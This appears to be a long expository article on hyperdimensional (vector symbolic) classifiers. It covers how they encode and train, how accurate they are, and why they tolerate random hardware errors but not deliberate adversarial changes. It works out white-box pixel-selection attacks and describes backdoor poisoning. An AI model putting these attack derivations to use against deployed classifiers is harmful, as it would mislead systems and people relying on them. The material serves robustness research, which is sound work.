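# Hyperdimensional computing and its vulnerability to adversarial manipulation

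## How a hyperdimensional classifier represents and classifies inputs

Hyperdimensional computing represents and processes data as very long vectors. A program represents each object it handles, such as a letter, the brightness of a pixel or a whole image, as a vector with thousands of components. A few arithmetic operations combine these vectors into new ones of the same length. To classify an input, the program converts it to a vector and finds the most similar vector in a short list with one vector per class. Many researchers call the field by its older name, vector symbolic architectures.

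The method appeals to designers of small devices such as wearables and sensors because it uses little energy, needs little training, and rarely changes its answer when a few memory cells are faulty. In *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers*, Yang and Ren (2020) argue that this resistance to random hardware errors does not imply resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose. They describe their paper as the first to attack such classifiers.

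### Hypervectors and similarity

The long vectors are called hypervectors. They typically have between 1,000 and 10,000 components, though some systems use more. In the simplest kind, each component is either +1 or −1, and a program picks each one at random with equal probability. No component means anything by itself, because the information is in the pattern as a whole.

To compare two hypervectors a and b with D components each, the program multiplies them component by component, adds up the products and divides by D:

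sim(a, b) = (1/D) Σ aᵢbᵢ

For vectors of +1 and −1, this number is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for identical vectors, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal). Some systems instead measure the share h of components in which the two vectors differ, called the normalised Hamming distance. The two measures are equivalent because sim = 1 − 2h, so orthogonal vectors have a Hamming distance of 0.5.

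Three vectors with eight components will serve for working the operations by hand:

a = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1)

b = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1)

c = (+1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1)

Any two of them agree in four places and differ in four, so every pair has a cosine of 0. Vectors with only eight components must be chosen to have this property, but vectors with thousands of components come close to it even when each component is set by a coin toss. Two such vectors agree in about half their places, and their cosine typically differs from zero by only about 1/√D, which is 0.01 for 10,000 components, so they are called near-orthogonal. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, report that at 10,000 dimensions, two random vectors almost certainly lie within 5 degrees of a right angle.

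A space with D dimensions has only D directions that are exactly orthogonal, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with D (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*). A designer can therefore represent a new symbol with a random vector and trust that it resembles none of the existing ones. A table called the item memory stores these basic vectors.

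### Binding, bundling and permutation

Binding ties two hypervectors together, for instance a property and its value. For vectors of +1 and −1 it is multiplication component by component, with the sign ⊙:

a ⊙ b = (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1)

The product a ⊙ b has a cosine of 0 with both a and b, so it resembles neither. Multiplying it by a again gives back b exactly, because every component of a squares to 1. Binding two vectors to the same third vector leaves their similarity unchanged.

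Bundling merges several hypervectors into one that resembles each of them. The program adds them and, if it wants components of +1 and −1 again, keeps only the sign of each sum, which amounts to a majority vote per component:

a + b + c = (3, −1, −1, 1, −3, 1, 1, −1)

sign(a + b + c) = (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1)

This vector agrees with each of a, b and c in six of eight places, so its cosine similarity to each is 0.5. The similarity decreases as more vectors are added to the bundle.

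Permutation reorders the components in a fixed way, usually by shifting them all along and moving those that fall off the end to the front. Shifting a by two places gives (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1), whose cosine with a is 0. A shift by one place gives −0.5, but only because a has so few components. Permutation is used to encode order. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (Du, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) encodes the word "good" by leaving the vector for g as it is, shifting the vector for the first o once, for the second o twice and for d three times, and then binding all four. Without the shifts, the two copies of o would multiply to a vector of ones, which has no effect on the product, so "good" would have the same code as "gd".

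The operations gain their use in combination. Schlegel and colleagues borrow an example from Pentti Kanerva, one of the founders of the field, in which a single vector holds a record about a country:

R = Name ⊙ USA + Currency ⊙ Dollar + Capital ⊙ Washington

To look up the currency, the program multiplies R by Currency. The middle term becomes Dollar, and the other two become vectors that resemble nothing in the item memory. The product has a cosine of about 0.58 with Dollar and close to 0 with every other stored symbol, so a search for the nearest entry returns Dollar. The two leftover terms are called crosstalk, which is interference that arises because the vectors in a sum are only nearly orthogonal.

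### Origins and model families

The founders of the field set out to represent structured information, not to build image classifiers. In the late 1980s, critics of neural networks argued that patterns of activity across many units could not do this. If a network represents a set of objects by adding their patterns, it loses the grouping, because "a with b, and c with d" gives the same sum as "a with c, and b with d". Binding was the answer to this objection. Paul Smolensky's 1990 version multiplied every component of one vector by every component of the other. This preserves everything but squares the length, so binding a pair of 10,000-component vectors produces 100 million numbers.

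Tony Plate solved the problem of growing length in the early 1990s. His Holographic Reduced Representations use circular convolution to fold the large table of products back into a vector of the original length. Component j of the result is the sum of all products of a component k of one vector and a component m of the other for which k + m equals j, with indices wrapping from the end of the vector back to the start. In the mid-1990s Kanerva introduced Binary Spatter Codes, which use only zeros and ones. Ross Gayler introduced Multiply-Add-Permute, the source of the operations above, in 1998. According to Kleyko and colleagues, Gayler introduced the term vector symbolic architectures in 2003 and Kanerva the term hyperdimensional computing in 2009.

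| Family | Components | Binding | Bundling | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holographic Reduced Representations | real numbers from a normal distribution | circular convolution | addition, then scaling to a fixed length | cosine |
| Binary Spatter Codes | 0 or 1 | exclusive or | majority vote | Hamming distance |
| Multiply-Add-Permute | usually +1 or −1 | multiplication | addition, often followed by the sign | cosine |

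The two lower rows describe the same system in different notation. Replacing 0 with +1 and 1 with −1 turns exclusive or (which gives 1 when its two inputs differ) into multiplication. Most of the classifiers that researchers have attacked are of this binary type.

### One digit through the pipeline

MNIST, the usual test set in this field, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. The classifier that Yang and Ren built for their attack closely follows the standard method.

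Before it sees any image, the program fills two tables. The first holds 784 random hypervectors P₁ to P₇₈₄, one for each pixel position, all near-orthogonal. The second holds 256 hypervectors V(0) to V(255), one for each brightness. These must not be independent, because a brightness of 100 ought to resemble 101 more than 200. So the program draws V(0) at random and makes each following vector by flipping D/(2 × 255) components of the one before, about 20 out of 10,000. After 255 steps half the components have changed, provided that no step undoes an earlier one, and black and white end up orthogonal. In between, similarity falls in a straight line:

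sim(V(u), V(v)) = 1 − |u − v|/255

Brightnesses of 100 and 151, for example, have a cosine of 0.8.

For a new image x with pixels x₁ to x₇₈₄, the program looks up the brightness vector of each pixel, binds it to the vector of that pixel's position, adds all 784 products and takes the sign:

H(x) = sign( Σ Pᵢ ⊙ V(xᵢ) )

H(x) is the query hypervector. Because the sum has an even number of terms (784), some of its components are exactly zero, roughly 285 in 10,000 if each term's sign is like an independent, fair coin toss. Yang and Ren consider either choosing +1 or −1 at random for these components or always using the same sign.

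The formula hides a fairly simple notion of similarity. Suppose the program encodes two images x and y and compares the sums before taking signs. Each of the 784 pixel products from x meets each of the 784 from y. Where the positions differ, the random position vectors make the contribution close to zero. Where the positions match, the position vector cancels and leaves the similarity of the two brightnesses. What remains is

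similarity of x and y ≈ 1 − (1/784) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|/255

plus crosstalk. Two images are similar to the extent that their pixels have similar brightness in the same places, and that is all the encoder measures. Strokes, loops and outlines play no part in it, and an image shifted by a few pixels may count as a quite different one. Taking signs afterwards bends this relation without changing its direction.

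In the last step, the program compares H(x) with ten stored class hypervectors, C(0) to C(9), one for each digit. It picks the class with the highest cosine or, equivalently, the shortest Hamming distance. The model consists of 784 + 256 + 10 = 1,050 hypervectors, which take up about 1.3 megabytes at one bit per component.

Other published models depart from this recipe in ways that matter for attacks. *HDTest* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) draws the brightness vectors independently at random. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 therefore changes its product as much as changing it from black to white, so faint noise over a whole image can disturb the query hypervector heavily. *Primitive-Driven Acceleration of Hyperdimensional Computing for Real-Time Image Classification* (Parikh, Arockiaraj and Prasanna, 2026) also uses independent brightness vectors, but divides the image into 100 patches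 of 3 by 3 pixels and adds up the pixel products within each patch. It then shifts each sum by a number of places that depends on the patch, and adds the shifted sums together.

### Encoders without look-up tables

The encoder is the part of a classifier that turns an input into a hypervector, and two other designs are common. Random projection does without position and brightness tables. The program treats the image as a list x of 784 numbers, multiplies it by a random matrix R with D rows, and takes the sign of each result:

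H(x) = sign(Rx)

Each row of R defines a plane through the origin, and the sign records which side of that plane the image is on. Two inputs at an angle θ fall on different sides of a random plane with probability θ/180°, so images 18° apart differ in about a tenth of their components. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) proves that this encoder preserves angles up to a small additive error, and that this error, unlike the table method's, does not grow with the number of input features. Dimming an entire image by half does not change its encoding, because the angle stays the same, whereas the table method would encode the dimmed image differently.

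The other design passes the projection through a cosine function. With random weights wⱼ and a random phase bⱼ for each component,

Hⱼ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

If the weights come from a normal distribution, the sum of products of two such vectors approximates exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ℓ²), where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs and ℓ is a width that the designer sets. Similarity is then high for close inputs and falls smoothly with distance. Such functions are kernels, and a large body of older theory covers classifiers that rely on them. *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) treats the whole pipeline as an approximate kernel machine. In this treatment, random projection without the sign step corresponds to a linear kernel, and the cosine encoder corresponds to a broad and more expressive family of kernels that depend only on the difference between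 two inputs.

The choice of encoder also determines which methods an attacker can use. A look-up table switches between separate stored vectors, so it has no gradient to follow, which is why Yang and Ren attacked their model with repeated queries. An encoder that uses a projection or a cosine has a gradient everywhere, at least until the sign step, so attackers can use the gradient-based methods they use on neural networks. Findings about one encoder may therefore not hold for another.

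### Training

A typical application passes through encoding, training and inference, as *Compiler-Driven Approximation Tuning for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) describes it, and the basic form of training is only a sum. The program encodes every training image once and bundles the results class by class:

C(k) = sign( Σ H(x) ), where the sum runs over all training images x with the label k

For MNIST, each class hypervector is a majority vote among roughly 6,000 images. Training uses no gradients or repeated passes and does not depend on the order of the examples, but accuracy suffers. *ScalableHD* (2025) attributes the poor results of one-pass training partly to an encoding that cannot adapt to the data. The majority vote also weights every image equally, whether it is typical, redundant or mislabelled.

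Most systems therefore add retraining. The program classifies the training images with the model it has and, for each mistake, adds the image's hypervector to the class it belongs to and subtracts it from the class that won:

C(correct) ← C(correct) + H(x)

C(wrong) ← C(wrong) − H(x)

This is the rule that Ma and Jiao (2022), in *Hyperdimensional Computing vs. Neural Networks*, give as the standard one. Du and colleagues trace the idea to the perceptron, an early type of artificial neuron. A refined version scales each correction by how far the image's hypervector still is from the class in question. In the form that Parikh and colleagues use, with s for the cosine between the image and a class and η for a learning rate,

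C(correct) ← C(correct) + η(1 − σ(correct)) H(x)

C(wrong) ← C(wrong) − η(1 − σ(wrong)) H(x), with σ = (s + 1)/2

If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.20 to its own class and 0.24 to the wrong class the classifier chose, retraining with η = 1 adds 0.40 times the image's hypervector to the correct class and subtracts 0.38 times it from the wrong one. The change would be smaller for an image that was already close to its own class. In tests on MNIST, retraining raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points.

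Ma and Jiao point out that a hyperdimensional classifier closely resembles a small neural network. When the encoder multiplies feature values by stored vectors and adds up the results, the item memory acts as a first layer of weights, the sign function as the activation function and the class hypervectors as a second layer. During training, a neural network adjusts each weight separately, whereas a hyperdimensional classifier keeps the first layer at its random values and changes the second only by adding or subtracting encoded training examples.

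Designers can also train the frozen layer. In *THDC*, Dejonghe and Leroux (2026) do this with backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks. Their system starts with random position and brightness vectors, encodes each image in the usual way and passes the result through one layer of binary weights. It then adjusts both the weights and the vectors to reduce the classification error. Because the sign step has no useful slope, training relies on a common workaround called the straight-through estimator, which treats the step as if it were smooth. After training, the binary weights become the class hypervectors, and classification works as in the standard pipeline.

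### Uses and present accuracy

Researchers have applied the method to hand gestures, speech, DNA sequences, seizure detection, language identification, power plant faults and robot navigation. The inputs are often sensor signals, and researchers usually choose the method for its speed or low energy use. Parikh and colleagues classify a digit in 0.09 milliseconds on a programmable chip, compared with 4.4 milliseconds for the same model on a graphics processor and 118 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

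Hyperdimensional classifiers do less well on accuracy. The table below gives the percentage of images classified correctly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, where guessing scores 10%).

| Model | What gradient methods train | Components | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
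| Standard model with retraining (Ma and Jiao) | nothing | 10,000 | 90.9 | – | 30.3 |
| LeHDC, a 2022 method (Ma and Jiao) | class hypervectors | 10,000 | 94.7 | – | 46.1 |
| Converted two-layer network (Ma and Jiao) | both layers | 10,000 | 96.7 | – | 51.1 |
| Patch encoder (Parikh and colleagues) | nothing | 10,000 | 95.7 | 85.1 | – |
| THDC, short vectors (Dejonghe and Leroux) | item memory and class hypervectors | 64 | 94.5 | – | – |
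| THDC, best result on CIFAR-10 (Dejonghe and Leroux) | item memory and class hypervectors | 1,000 or 2,000 | – | – | 48.5 |

(The text of the THDC paper places its best CIFAR-10 result at 2,000 components, the conclusion at 1,000.)

Hyperdimensional models now come fairly close to small networks on handwritten digits, which are an easy task, but they do much worse on photographs. Dejonghe and Leroux write that their own CIFAR-10 result is still not competitive with deep neural networks, though neither they nor Parikh and colleagues give a deep network's score for comparison. Better training raised the CIFAR-10 score from 30% to about 50%, but the 2026 result is no higher than the best one from 2022. These results still fit Ma and Jiao's 2022 explanation that a hyperdimensional classifier can learn no more than the shallow network it corresponds to.

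Trainable models can be much smaller than standard ones. Standard models need thousands of components because their vectors are random, whereas a trained model can work with 64. However, the usual explanation of why the method tolerates errors relies on very long random vectors being nearly orthogonal, so it does not apply to a model this small. A cosine of 0.125 between two random 64-component vectors is not unusual. Robustness results for standard models therefore cannot be assumed to hold for trained ones without new tests.

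### What an attacker may do and see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Studies of images measure the size of the change in several ways: the number of altered pixels, the sum of all changes in brightness (the L1 distance), or the straight-line distance between the old and new images (the L2 distance). Changing a hundred pixels by one level each gives the same L1 distance as changing one pixel by a hundred levels, but the single change has ten times the L2 distance.

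In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training examples or their labels, which corrupts the class hypervectors through the sums and corrections of the training rules. One form of poisoning aims to create a backdoor, so that the trained model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, such as a small white square in one corner. When the trigger is present, the model gives the output the attacker wants.

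How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can observe. A black-box attacker submits inputs and sees only the returned labels, while a grey-box attacker also sees similarity scores. In Yang and Ren's set-up, the classifier returns the label and the Hamming distance, but the attacker does not know how it maps images to hypervectors. The attacker can use the distance to tell whether a change has brought the image closer to being misclassified, even when the label stays the same. Ma and colleagues also assume a grey-box setting, and guide their search with the cosine between the query hypervector and a class hypervector.

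A white-box attacker has the whole model: the item memory or projection matrix, the class hypervectors and the rule for ties. This attacker can compute the effect of any change to an input without querying the system. Someone who knows only the public design cannot do this, because each system draws its own random vectors. They can still build a substitute with a different draw, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real system. This is called a transfer attack.

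## Why random errors cancel out and chosen changes do not

Hyperdimensional classifiers tolerate random errors because roughly as many errors favour one class as another, so the comparison between classes hardly changes. An attacker can choose changes that all favour the same class, and their effects add up. A few short calculations, mostly for hypervectors with 10,000 components, show how much larger the effect of chosen changes is.

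### Chance similarity between random hypervectors

For two random hypervectors, the 1/√D given earlier is the standard deviation of the cosine, so larger values do occur. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, limits how often the cosine strays far from 0:

P(|cosine| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−μ²D/2)

For μ = 0.05, the exponent is −12.5 and the bound is about 7 in a million. The true probability is lower, about 6 in 10 million.

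A classifier holds many vectors, and every pair should be near-orthogonal. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, by Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, adds up the bound over all pairs in a table of m vectors and finds that the chance that any pair has a cosine of μ or more is at most m² exp(−μ²D/2). For the 784 position vectors of the digit classifier, the chance that any pair has a cosine of 0.07 or more is at most 14 in a million.

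These results describe random draws, so they apply to two vectors only if nobody chose one with knowledge of the other. Someone who can read a stored hypervector can construct a vector with almost any cosine to it, and Hoeffding's inequality does not limit that choice.

### What a bundle keeps of its members

A bundle becomes less similar to each of its members as it grows, at a rate that can be calculated. When the bundle is the majority vote of n random hypervectors, with n odd, a member decides the result in a given component only if the other n − 1 votes are tied. Otherwise its vote makes no difference, and it agrees with the result half the time. Its cosine with the bundle is therefore the probability that the other votes tie.

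With three vectors, the other two votes tie in two of four cases, so the cosine is 0.5, as in the earlier eight-component example. With five, the other four votes tie in six of sixteen cases, so the cosine is 0.375. With 101, it is 0.08, and for large n it is close to 0.8/√n. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves the same square-root decline.

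A cosine of 0.08 is still eight standard deviations above that of an unrelated vector. With 6,000 random vectors, about the number of training images per digit, it would be 0.01, too small to distinguish from noise. Class hypervectors still work because images of the same digit resemble one another, so the vote keeps what they share and loses most of what is particular to each.

When the program rounds also matters. If it rounds to +1 and −1 after every addition instead of once at the end, each new vector halves the earlier vectors' similarity to the result. Clarkson and colleagues show that the first of ten vectors then has a cosine of only 0.002 with the result, compared with 0.25 when all ten are added before rounding. With rounding after every addition, the last vector has a cosine of 0.5.

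The number of vectors a plain sum can reliably hold depends on how they are chosen. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* gives two guarantees for a program that counts a symbol as present when its similarity to the sum is more than half that of a perfect match. For a table of 1,000 symbols, 10,000 components and a 1% risk of failure, the first guarantee allows about 100 symbols, provided that someone fixes the set before the program draws the vectors. The second allows 8 symbols but covers every possible set, including one that someone chose by searching the table for vectors that interfere with each other. Both figures are cautious, and a real sum may hold more. But the number of components needed grows in proportion to the size of the set under the first guarantee and with its square under the second.

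### Random flips and chosen flips

A classifier's answer depends on the margin, the gap between an input's similarity to its own class and its similarity to the nearest other class. If a query hypervector has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with its own class, A, and 0.30 with the nearest other class, B, the margin is 0.05. The number of components that must flip to change the answer depends on whether the flips are random or chosen.

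The following calculation is the author's own. It assumes that the query and both class hypervectors consist of +1 and −1, and that A and B differ in 4,000 of their 10,000 components. In the other 6,000, a flip changes both similarities by the same amount and leaves the margin alone. Among the 4,000 that count, a margin of 0.05 means that the query matches A in 2,125 and B in 1,875. (The margin is twice the difference, divided by D.)

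Now suppose a faulty memory flips 1,000 components (10%) at random. On average, 600 of these flips don't affect the margin, about 212 remove a match with A, and about 188 remove a match with B. The query then matches A in about 2,100 places and B in about 1,900, and the margin is 0.04. In general, flipping a random share p of the components multiplies the margin by 1 − 2p on average, so the expected margin reaches zero only when half of all components have flipped. In this example, chance moves the margin by about 0.008 in either direction, far too little to bring it to zero.

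An attacker who could choose components would flip only those where the query matches A but not B. Each flip turns a match with A into a match with B and lowers the margin by 4/D, or 0.0004. After 125 flips, the query matches each class in 2,000 places and the margin is zero, so one more flip changes the answer. The attacker therefore needs to flip about 1.25% of the components, while flipping a random 10% removes only a fifth of the margin.

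The same calculation for shorter and longer vectors, with A and B again differing in 40% of components, gives these results:

| | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 | D = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after random flips of 10% (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.04 ± 0.024 | 0.04 ± 0.008 | 0.04 ± 0.002 |
| Chance that these random flips change the answer | about 5% | less than 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
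| Chosen flips that close a margin of 0.05 | 13 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Share of all components | about 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |

Longer vectors make random errors harmless but do not protect against chosen ones. The attacker has to flip more components in a longer vector, but the share of components to flip is always a quarter of the margin.

*Creating Intelligence* (2026) repeats the common claim that a hypervector with a few hundred changed bits stays much closer to its original value than to any unrelated hypervector. This is correct, and after 125 flips the query still has a cosine of 0.975 with its original. But a classifier compares the query with class hypervectors, and two of these may be almost equally similar to it. A small change in the right direction is then enough to change the predicted class.

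The published theory contains the same contrast. For look-ups in a sum, *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* derives one bound for random noise in every component and another for an arbitrary disturbance of limited length. The random noise that the first bound permits is longer than the disturbance that the second permits by a factor of

√(D / (2 ln(2m/δ)))

where m is the number of symbols and δ the accepted risk of failure. For 1,000 symbols and a risk of 1%, the factor is about 20 at 10,000 components and 64 at 100,000. The paper also considers an adversary who corrupts components of an encoded input, and finds that the tolerable number grows in proportion to D, which again means a roughly constant share. Its formula counts each corrupted component as a change of 1. A flip from +1 to −1 is a change of 2, so for flips the limit is half of what the formula gives.

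A guarantee against errors can depend on the errors being independent of the stored data. Clarkson and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in a theorem about Hopfield networks, a simple type of memory that restores a stored vector from a damaged copy. For 100 random vectors of 10,000 components and a 1% risk of failure, the theorem allows errors in nearly 12% of the components, provided the positions of the errors are fixed before the vectors are drawn, or without knowledge of them.

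How an adversary chooses its changes does not matter this much in every system. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) tested a more recent relative of the Hopfield network against two types of adversary. At the tested settings, recovery depended on the size of the disturbance and not on how the adversary chose it. However, this kind of memory pulls a damaged vector back towards a stored one, while a standard hyperdimensional classifier makes a single comparison and corrects nothing, so the result is weak evidence about the classifier's safety.

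### From components to pixels

Most attackers cannot change the query hypervector directly. They change the input, and the encoder determines which components of the hypervector flip. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* leaves this case largely open. It notes that an encoder can preserve distances between inputs without being particularly robust to noise in them, and that this robustness varies by encoder.

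*HD3C* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how input changes affect a classifier of heart sounds and other medical data, which uses position and value tables and a majority vote. Suppose each feature changes by at most a share δ of its range. As D grows, the expected upper limit on the distance between the old and new hypervectors tends to g(δ), which rises with δ and does not depend on D. Since the theorem restricts only the size of the change, its limit should cover chosen changes as well as random ones. The theorem limits how far a hypervector can move, but whether that move crosses into another class depends on the margin. In the paper's experiment, 15% input noise lowered accuracy on heart sounds by 1.39%, but this result does not show how well the classifier would withstand an attacker.

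A classifier built on robust hypervectors can still fail on noisy inputs, even without an attacker. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) presents a theoretical argument that bundles and class prototypes are stable under bit flips, but it reports that classification collapsed when noise was added to the inputs, with predictions concentrated in some of the classes. It proposes a different encoder to fix this.

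For the digit classifier, a white-box attacker can work out the effect of every pixel exactly if the encoder omits its majority vote. The derivation is the author's own. It assumes that the encoder returns the plain sum F(x) = Σ Pᵢ ⊙ V(xᵢ), and that the class hypervectors still consist of +1 and −1 and so have equal length. Comparing cosines then gives the same winner as comparing these scores:

score of class k = (1/D) F(x)·C(k) = Σ tₖ(i, xᵢ)

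where tₖ(i, v) = (1/D) (Pᵢ ⊙ V(v))·C(k)

Each term depends on one pixel and one class. The attacker can compute the terms once for all 784 positions, 256 brightnesses and ten classes, about two million numbers in all. After that, the attacker can predict a score by looking up 784 terms and adding them.

Clarkson and colleagues' description of bundles leads to the same conclusion. They write a bundle as a matrix of item vectors multiplied by a list of zeros and ones that marks which items are present. An image is a list of 200,704 entries, one for each pairing of a position with a brightness, and 784 of them are ones. Every class score is a weighted sum of these entries.

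To make class B overtake class A, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. For each pixel, subtract its term for B from its term for A. The result is the pixel's contribution to A's lead.
2. Find the brightness that makes this contribution smallest, and note how far the lead would fall.
3. Rank the pixels by this fall and change them from the top of the list until the lead is gone.

No other selection reverses the ranking of these two classes with fewer pixels, because each pixel contributes separately and the top k pixels produce the largest fall that any k pixels can. If the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, the second step considers only the permitted brightnesses and the other steps stay the same. Repeating the procedure for all nine rivals and taking the smallest count gives the fewest pixels that cause any wrong answer. Forcing one particular answer may take more pixels, because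 that class must beat all the others at once.

In an invented example, a class score is the average similarity between the input and the training images of the class, ignoring crosstalk and the majority vote in the class hypervectors. At one position, the average brightness is 200 in images of A and 50 in images of B. The difference, as a fraction of the brightness range, is (200 − 50)/255 = 0.59. A white pixel there therefore adds 0.59/784 to A's lead, because the score averages over 784 pixels, and a black pixel subtracts the same amount. Changing the pixel from white to black lowers the lead by 1.18/784, or 0.0015, so 34 such changes, about 4% of the image, eliminate a lead of 0.05. In a real model, crosstalk slightly shifts each pixel's contribution, and an attacker who has computed the contributions can exploit these shifts too.

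### What the majority vote changes

With the majority vote, each component of the query hypervector records only which sign won among 784 votes, one from each pixel. The winning sign typically leads by around 28 votes. Changing one pixel can change the lead by at most two, so it affects only components where the vote is nearly tied.

If the position vectors are independent and random, changing one white pixel to black reverses its vote in half of the components, about 5,000. The outcome changes in 2.85% of these, so about 140 components flip (this calculation is also the author's own).

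That is more than the 125 flips that closed a margin of 0.05, but changing one pixel will rarely change the answer, because the attacker cannot control which components flip once the pixel is chosen. Many of the flips fall where A and B are equal, and most of the others cancel each other out. The attacker can only search for pixels whose flips happen to favour B.

The combined effect of several pixels is also no longer the sum of their individual effects. Painting one white pixel black flips about 140 components, but painting eight flips only about 310, because all eight reverse their votes in the same 5,000 components, where they partly offset one another. The ranked list is therefore only a first guess and does not guarantee finding the fewest pixels. A white-box attacker can still compute the exact result of any change before trying it, so the majority vote makes the search harder but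 does not rule out success.

Rounding also makes bundles harder to analyze. When bundling is plain addition, Clarkson and colleagues bound the error in estimating how many items two bundles share. When bundling rounds each sum to +1 or −1, their results cover only simpler questions, such as whether a bundle contains a given item.

### More components leave the boundary in place

Cosine encoders have no table of pixel terms, but their similarities approximate a kernel K(x, y), such as the exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ℓ²) given earlier. *FedQHD* (2026), which applies hypervectors to reinforcement learning, gives an approximation error of order 1/√D.

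What this means for an attacker follows in a few lines, again in a derivation of the author's own. Assume that a class hypervector is the plain average of its encoded training examples and that the classifier compares dot products. Then

score of class k ≈ average of K(x, y) over the training examples y of class k

The number of components affects only the error of this approximation. As it grows, the boundary between A and B approaches the set of inputs for which the two averages are equal. That set depends on the training examples and the width ℓ. Retraining moves the boundary by giving the examples different weights.

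Suppose inputs are single numbers, ℓ = 1, and each class has one training example, A at 0 and B at 1. The limiting boundary is then at 0.5. An input at 0.40 scores 0.923 for A and 0.835 for B. If an attacker moves it to 0.55, the scores become 0.860 and 0.904, so B leads by 0.044. With 100 components, the approximation error is of order 0.1, so either class could score higher. With 10,000 components, the error is of order 0.01 and B scores higher for nearly every draw of the random weights, so adding components makes the attack more reliable.

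Reducing each component to one of two values does not avoid the problem. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* describes a 2009 method by Raginsky and Lazebnik that does this to cosine encodings. The Hamming distances between the resulting encodings stay between two fixed functions of the kernel, apart from a distortion term.

Random projection and position-value tables also approximate similarities that do not depend on D, though the guarantee for tables is much weaker. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, the error stays small for all pairs of inputs at once if D grows with the fourth power of the number of features, or for a pair fixed in advance if D grows with the square. For a 784-pixel image, the first condition requires far more than 10,000 components.

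These limits also affect how well secret random vectors protect a classifier. Two cosine-encoder models with the same training data and the same ℓ but different random draws have slightly different boundaries. An adversarial example just past one model's boundary may fail on the other, but one well past the limiting boundary should be misclassified by both. The strip where the models disagree narrows as D grows. By this reasoning, keeping the random vectors secret does less to hinder an attacker who knows the design and the training data when the hypervectors are longer.

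## Experiments that corrupt the stored model

Most of the evidence that hyperdimensional classifiers are robust comes from fault injection. Researchers train a model, flip some of its stored bits at random and measure its accuracy again. The flips imitate errors caused by worn-out memory cells, radiation or low supply voltage. As Ma, Zhang and Jiao (2023) note in their survey *Robust Hyperdimensional Computing Against Cyber Attacks and Hardware Errors*, most studies damage only the associative memory, which holds the class hypervectors, and leave the item memory and arithmetic circuits intact.

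*Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) explains why such damage should do little harm. The operations work on each component separately, so a fault in one does not spread to the others, and the intact components still form a vector close to the original. The paper concludes that no particular bits in memory need extra protection.

### How many random flips a model survives

Models that store one bit per component come closest to this ideal. The survey by Ma and colleagues describes a 2017 experiment in which a classifier reached 97.8% accuracy with 1,000 of 10,000 bits wrong.

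Models that store larger numbers can be far more fragile than binary models. Amrouch, Imani and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing for Ultra-Efficient Edge AI*, flipped bits in class hypervectors with 3,000 to 10,000 components of 1, 8 or 16 bits each. Across three applications, they found no noticeable loss of accuracy at error rates of up to one bit in a million. That rate is low, since a ten-class model with 10,000 16-bit components per class holds 1.6 million bits and would have only one or two wrong. The survey reports that binary models for speech, human activity and medical diagnosis withstood error rates of up to one bit in a hundred, or 1,000 wrong bits in a model with ten classes and 10,000 components per class.

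The difference arises because some bits of a larger number matter more than others. In a 16-bit number, the leading bit counts 32,768 times as much as the last one, so a single flip can make one component dominate the comparison. Flips are most harmful when the stored values are small and leave the leading bits unused. A method called ScaleHD, which the survey also covers, multiplies the class hypervectors so that their values fill the available range. The same flip then causes a smaller relative error, and the model tolerates error rates up to 10,000 times higher.

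Two other studies measured the effect of precision at a much higher error rate, with 10% of bits flipped and 4,000 components:

- *MIMHD* (2021) injected the flips into both the encoding and the search for the nearest class. Accuracy fell by 4.1% with 2-bit components and by 12.4% with 8-bit components.
- *DistHD* (2023) flipped bits in the memory that held the model. The 1-bit version was 10.35 times as robust as a neural network and 4.13 times as robust as the 8-bit version.

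Dividing one DistHD ratio by the other shows that the 8-bit model is only about 2.5 times as robust as the network, so storing one bit per component accounts for more of the advantage than the rest of the design does.

The evidence on vector length is less consistent. In DistHD, an 8-bit model with 4,000 components was 1.43 times as robust as one with 500. Amrouch and colleagues found that shorter vectors generally tolerated more errors. They reason that a flip shifts the stored value by less, but this explains the effect of precision, not length. *A Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifier for Inference on Tiny Devices* (2022) tested a trained model whose vectors were orders of magnitude shorter than those of standard models. It withstood random flips in its class vectors about as well as standard models did, according to the paper because each bit of the short vectors is still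 equally important.

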